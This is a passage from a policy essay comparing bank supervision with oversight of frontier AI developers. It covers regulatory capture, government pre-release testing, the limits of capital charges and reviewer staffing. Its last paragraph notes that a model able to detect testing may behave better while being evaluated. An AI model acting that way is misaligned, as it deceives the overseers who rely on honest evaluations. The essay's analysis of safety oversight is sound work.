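The Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and the vice president praised this approach when the accord was announced, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

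Others distrust Amodei's role for nearly the opposite reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition pushes companies to be reckless, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race. This objection applies to voluntary arrangements and to letting developers design the rules, but not to supervisors who answer to the public, and if anything it supports Wills's argument.

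A government reviewer without enough staff or authority may not change much either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed US framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement's effect would depend on the centre's staffing. Tech Policy Press criticises the government's existing review process for being secret and giving developers no proper way to challenge a decision. It also reports that the administration told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments.

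### Where banks are a poor guide

A bank's shareholders bear its losses first, but much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people with no connection to the developer. If a developer has $50 billion of equity and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected damage is $500 million a year. The owners can lose only their equity, so their expected loss is $50 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the owners more than it saved them. If the harm included many deaths, no amount of capital could make up for it.

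One reply is that banks also harm outsiders, as the 2008 crisis showed, and that this is why governments supervise them. The difference in who bears the losses is then a reason to supervise AI developers more strictly. That seems right, but it supports inspections and controls and gives little support to a capital charge, except for smaller harms that a developer could pay for.

Timing is a harder problem. When examiners acted too late at Silicon Valley Bank, the authorities could still close the bank and protect its depositors. There may be no equivalent remedy once someone has used a model to help release a dangerous virus, or has stolen and copied its weights (the numbers that make it work). An AI supervisor would therefore have to act on risks that are small in any one year. The OCC and FDIC's new standard for an unsafe practice usually requires future harm to be "likely", which would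 rule out acting on a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe.

Bank examiners also have legal powers and long experience. The OCC dates from 1863, and its examiners have seen many banks fail. Nobody has seen an AI developer fail in the way regulators fear most, so a new supervisor would know less about which warning signs matter. Wills argues that supervisors acquire expertise by supervising, and should start before they need it.

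A government could easily afford enough staff to review frontier AI developers regularly. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five of them, compared with thousands of US banks. METR's work at Anthropic took about 28 weeks of one person's time. Reviewing each of five developers twice a year, on each of the four main risks in the EU's code, would take 40 reviews of that size, or a little over 20 people working all year. The true number is probably higher, because the reviewers would need rare skills and METR was working with a company that wanted it there.

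The idea of validation fits general-purpose AI badly. A bank's validators can compare a forecast of mortgage defaults with actual defaults, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and so no single outcome to check it against. The same system may write a poem, diagnose a rash and search a company's network for weaknesses. Its abilities also change when someone gives it new tools, even if the model stays the same.

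Validators can partly avoid this problem by testing claims about harm instead of fitness for a use. A developer might claim that its model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, or that its safeguards stop the model from helping. Outsiders can try to refute such a claim, and one counterexample is enough. Businesses that use the model can validate it for their own narrower purposes, as the OCC's framework suggests for a bank's refund agent.

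The replies also have limits. Failing to make a model misbehave is weak evidence that it is safe if the testers had little time or imagination, or if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better. The second problem doesn't arise with a mortgage model, which can't detect that it is being validated.
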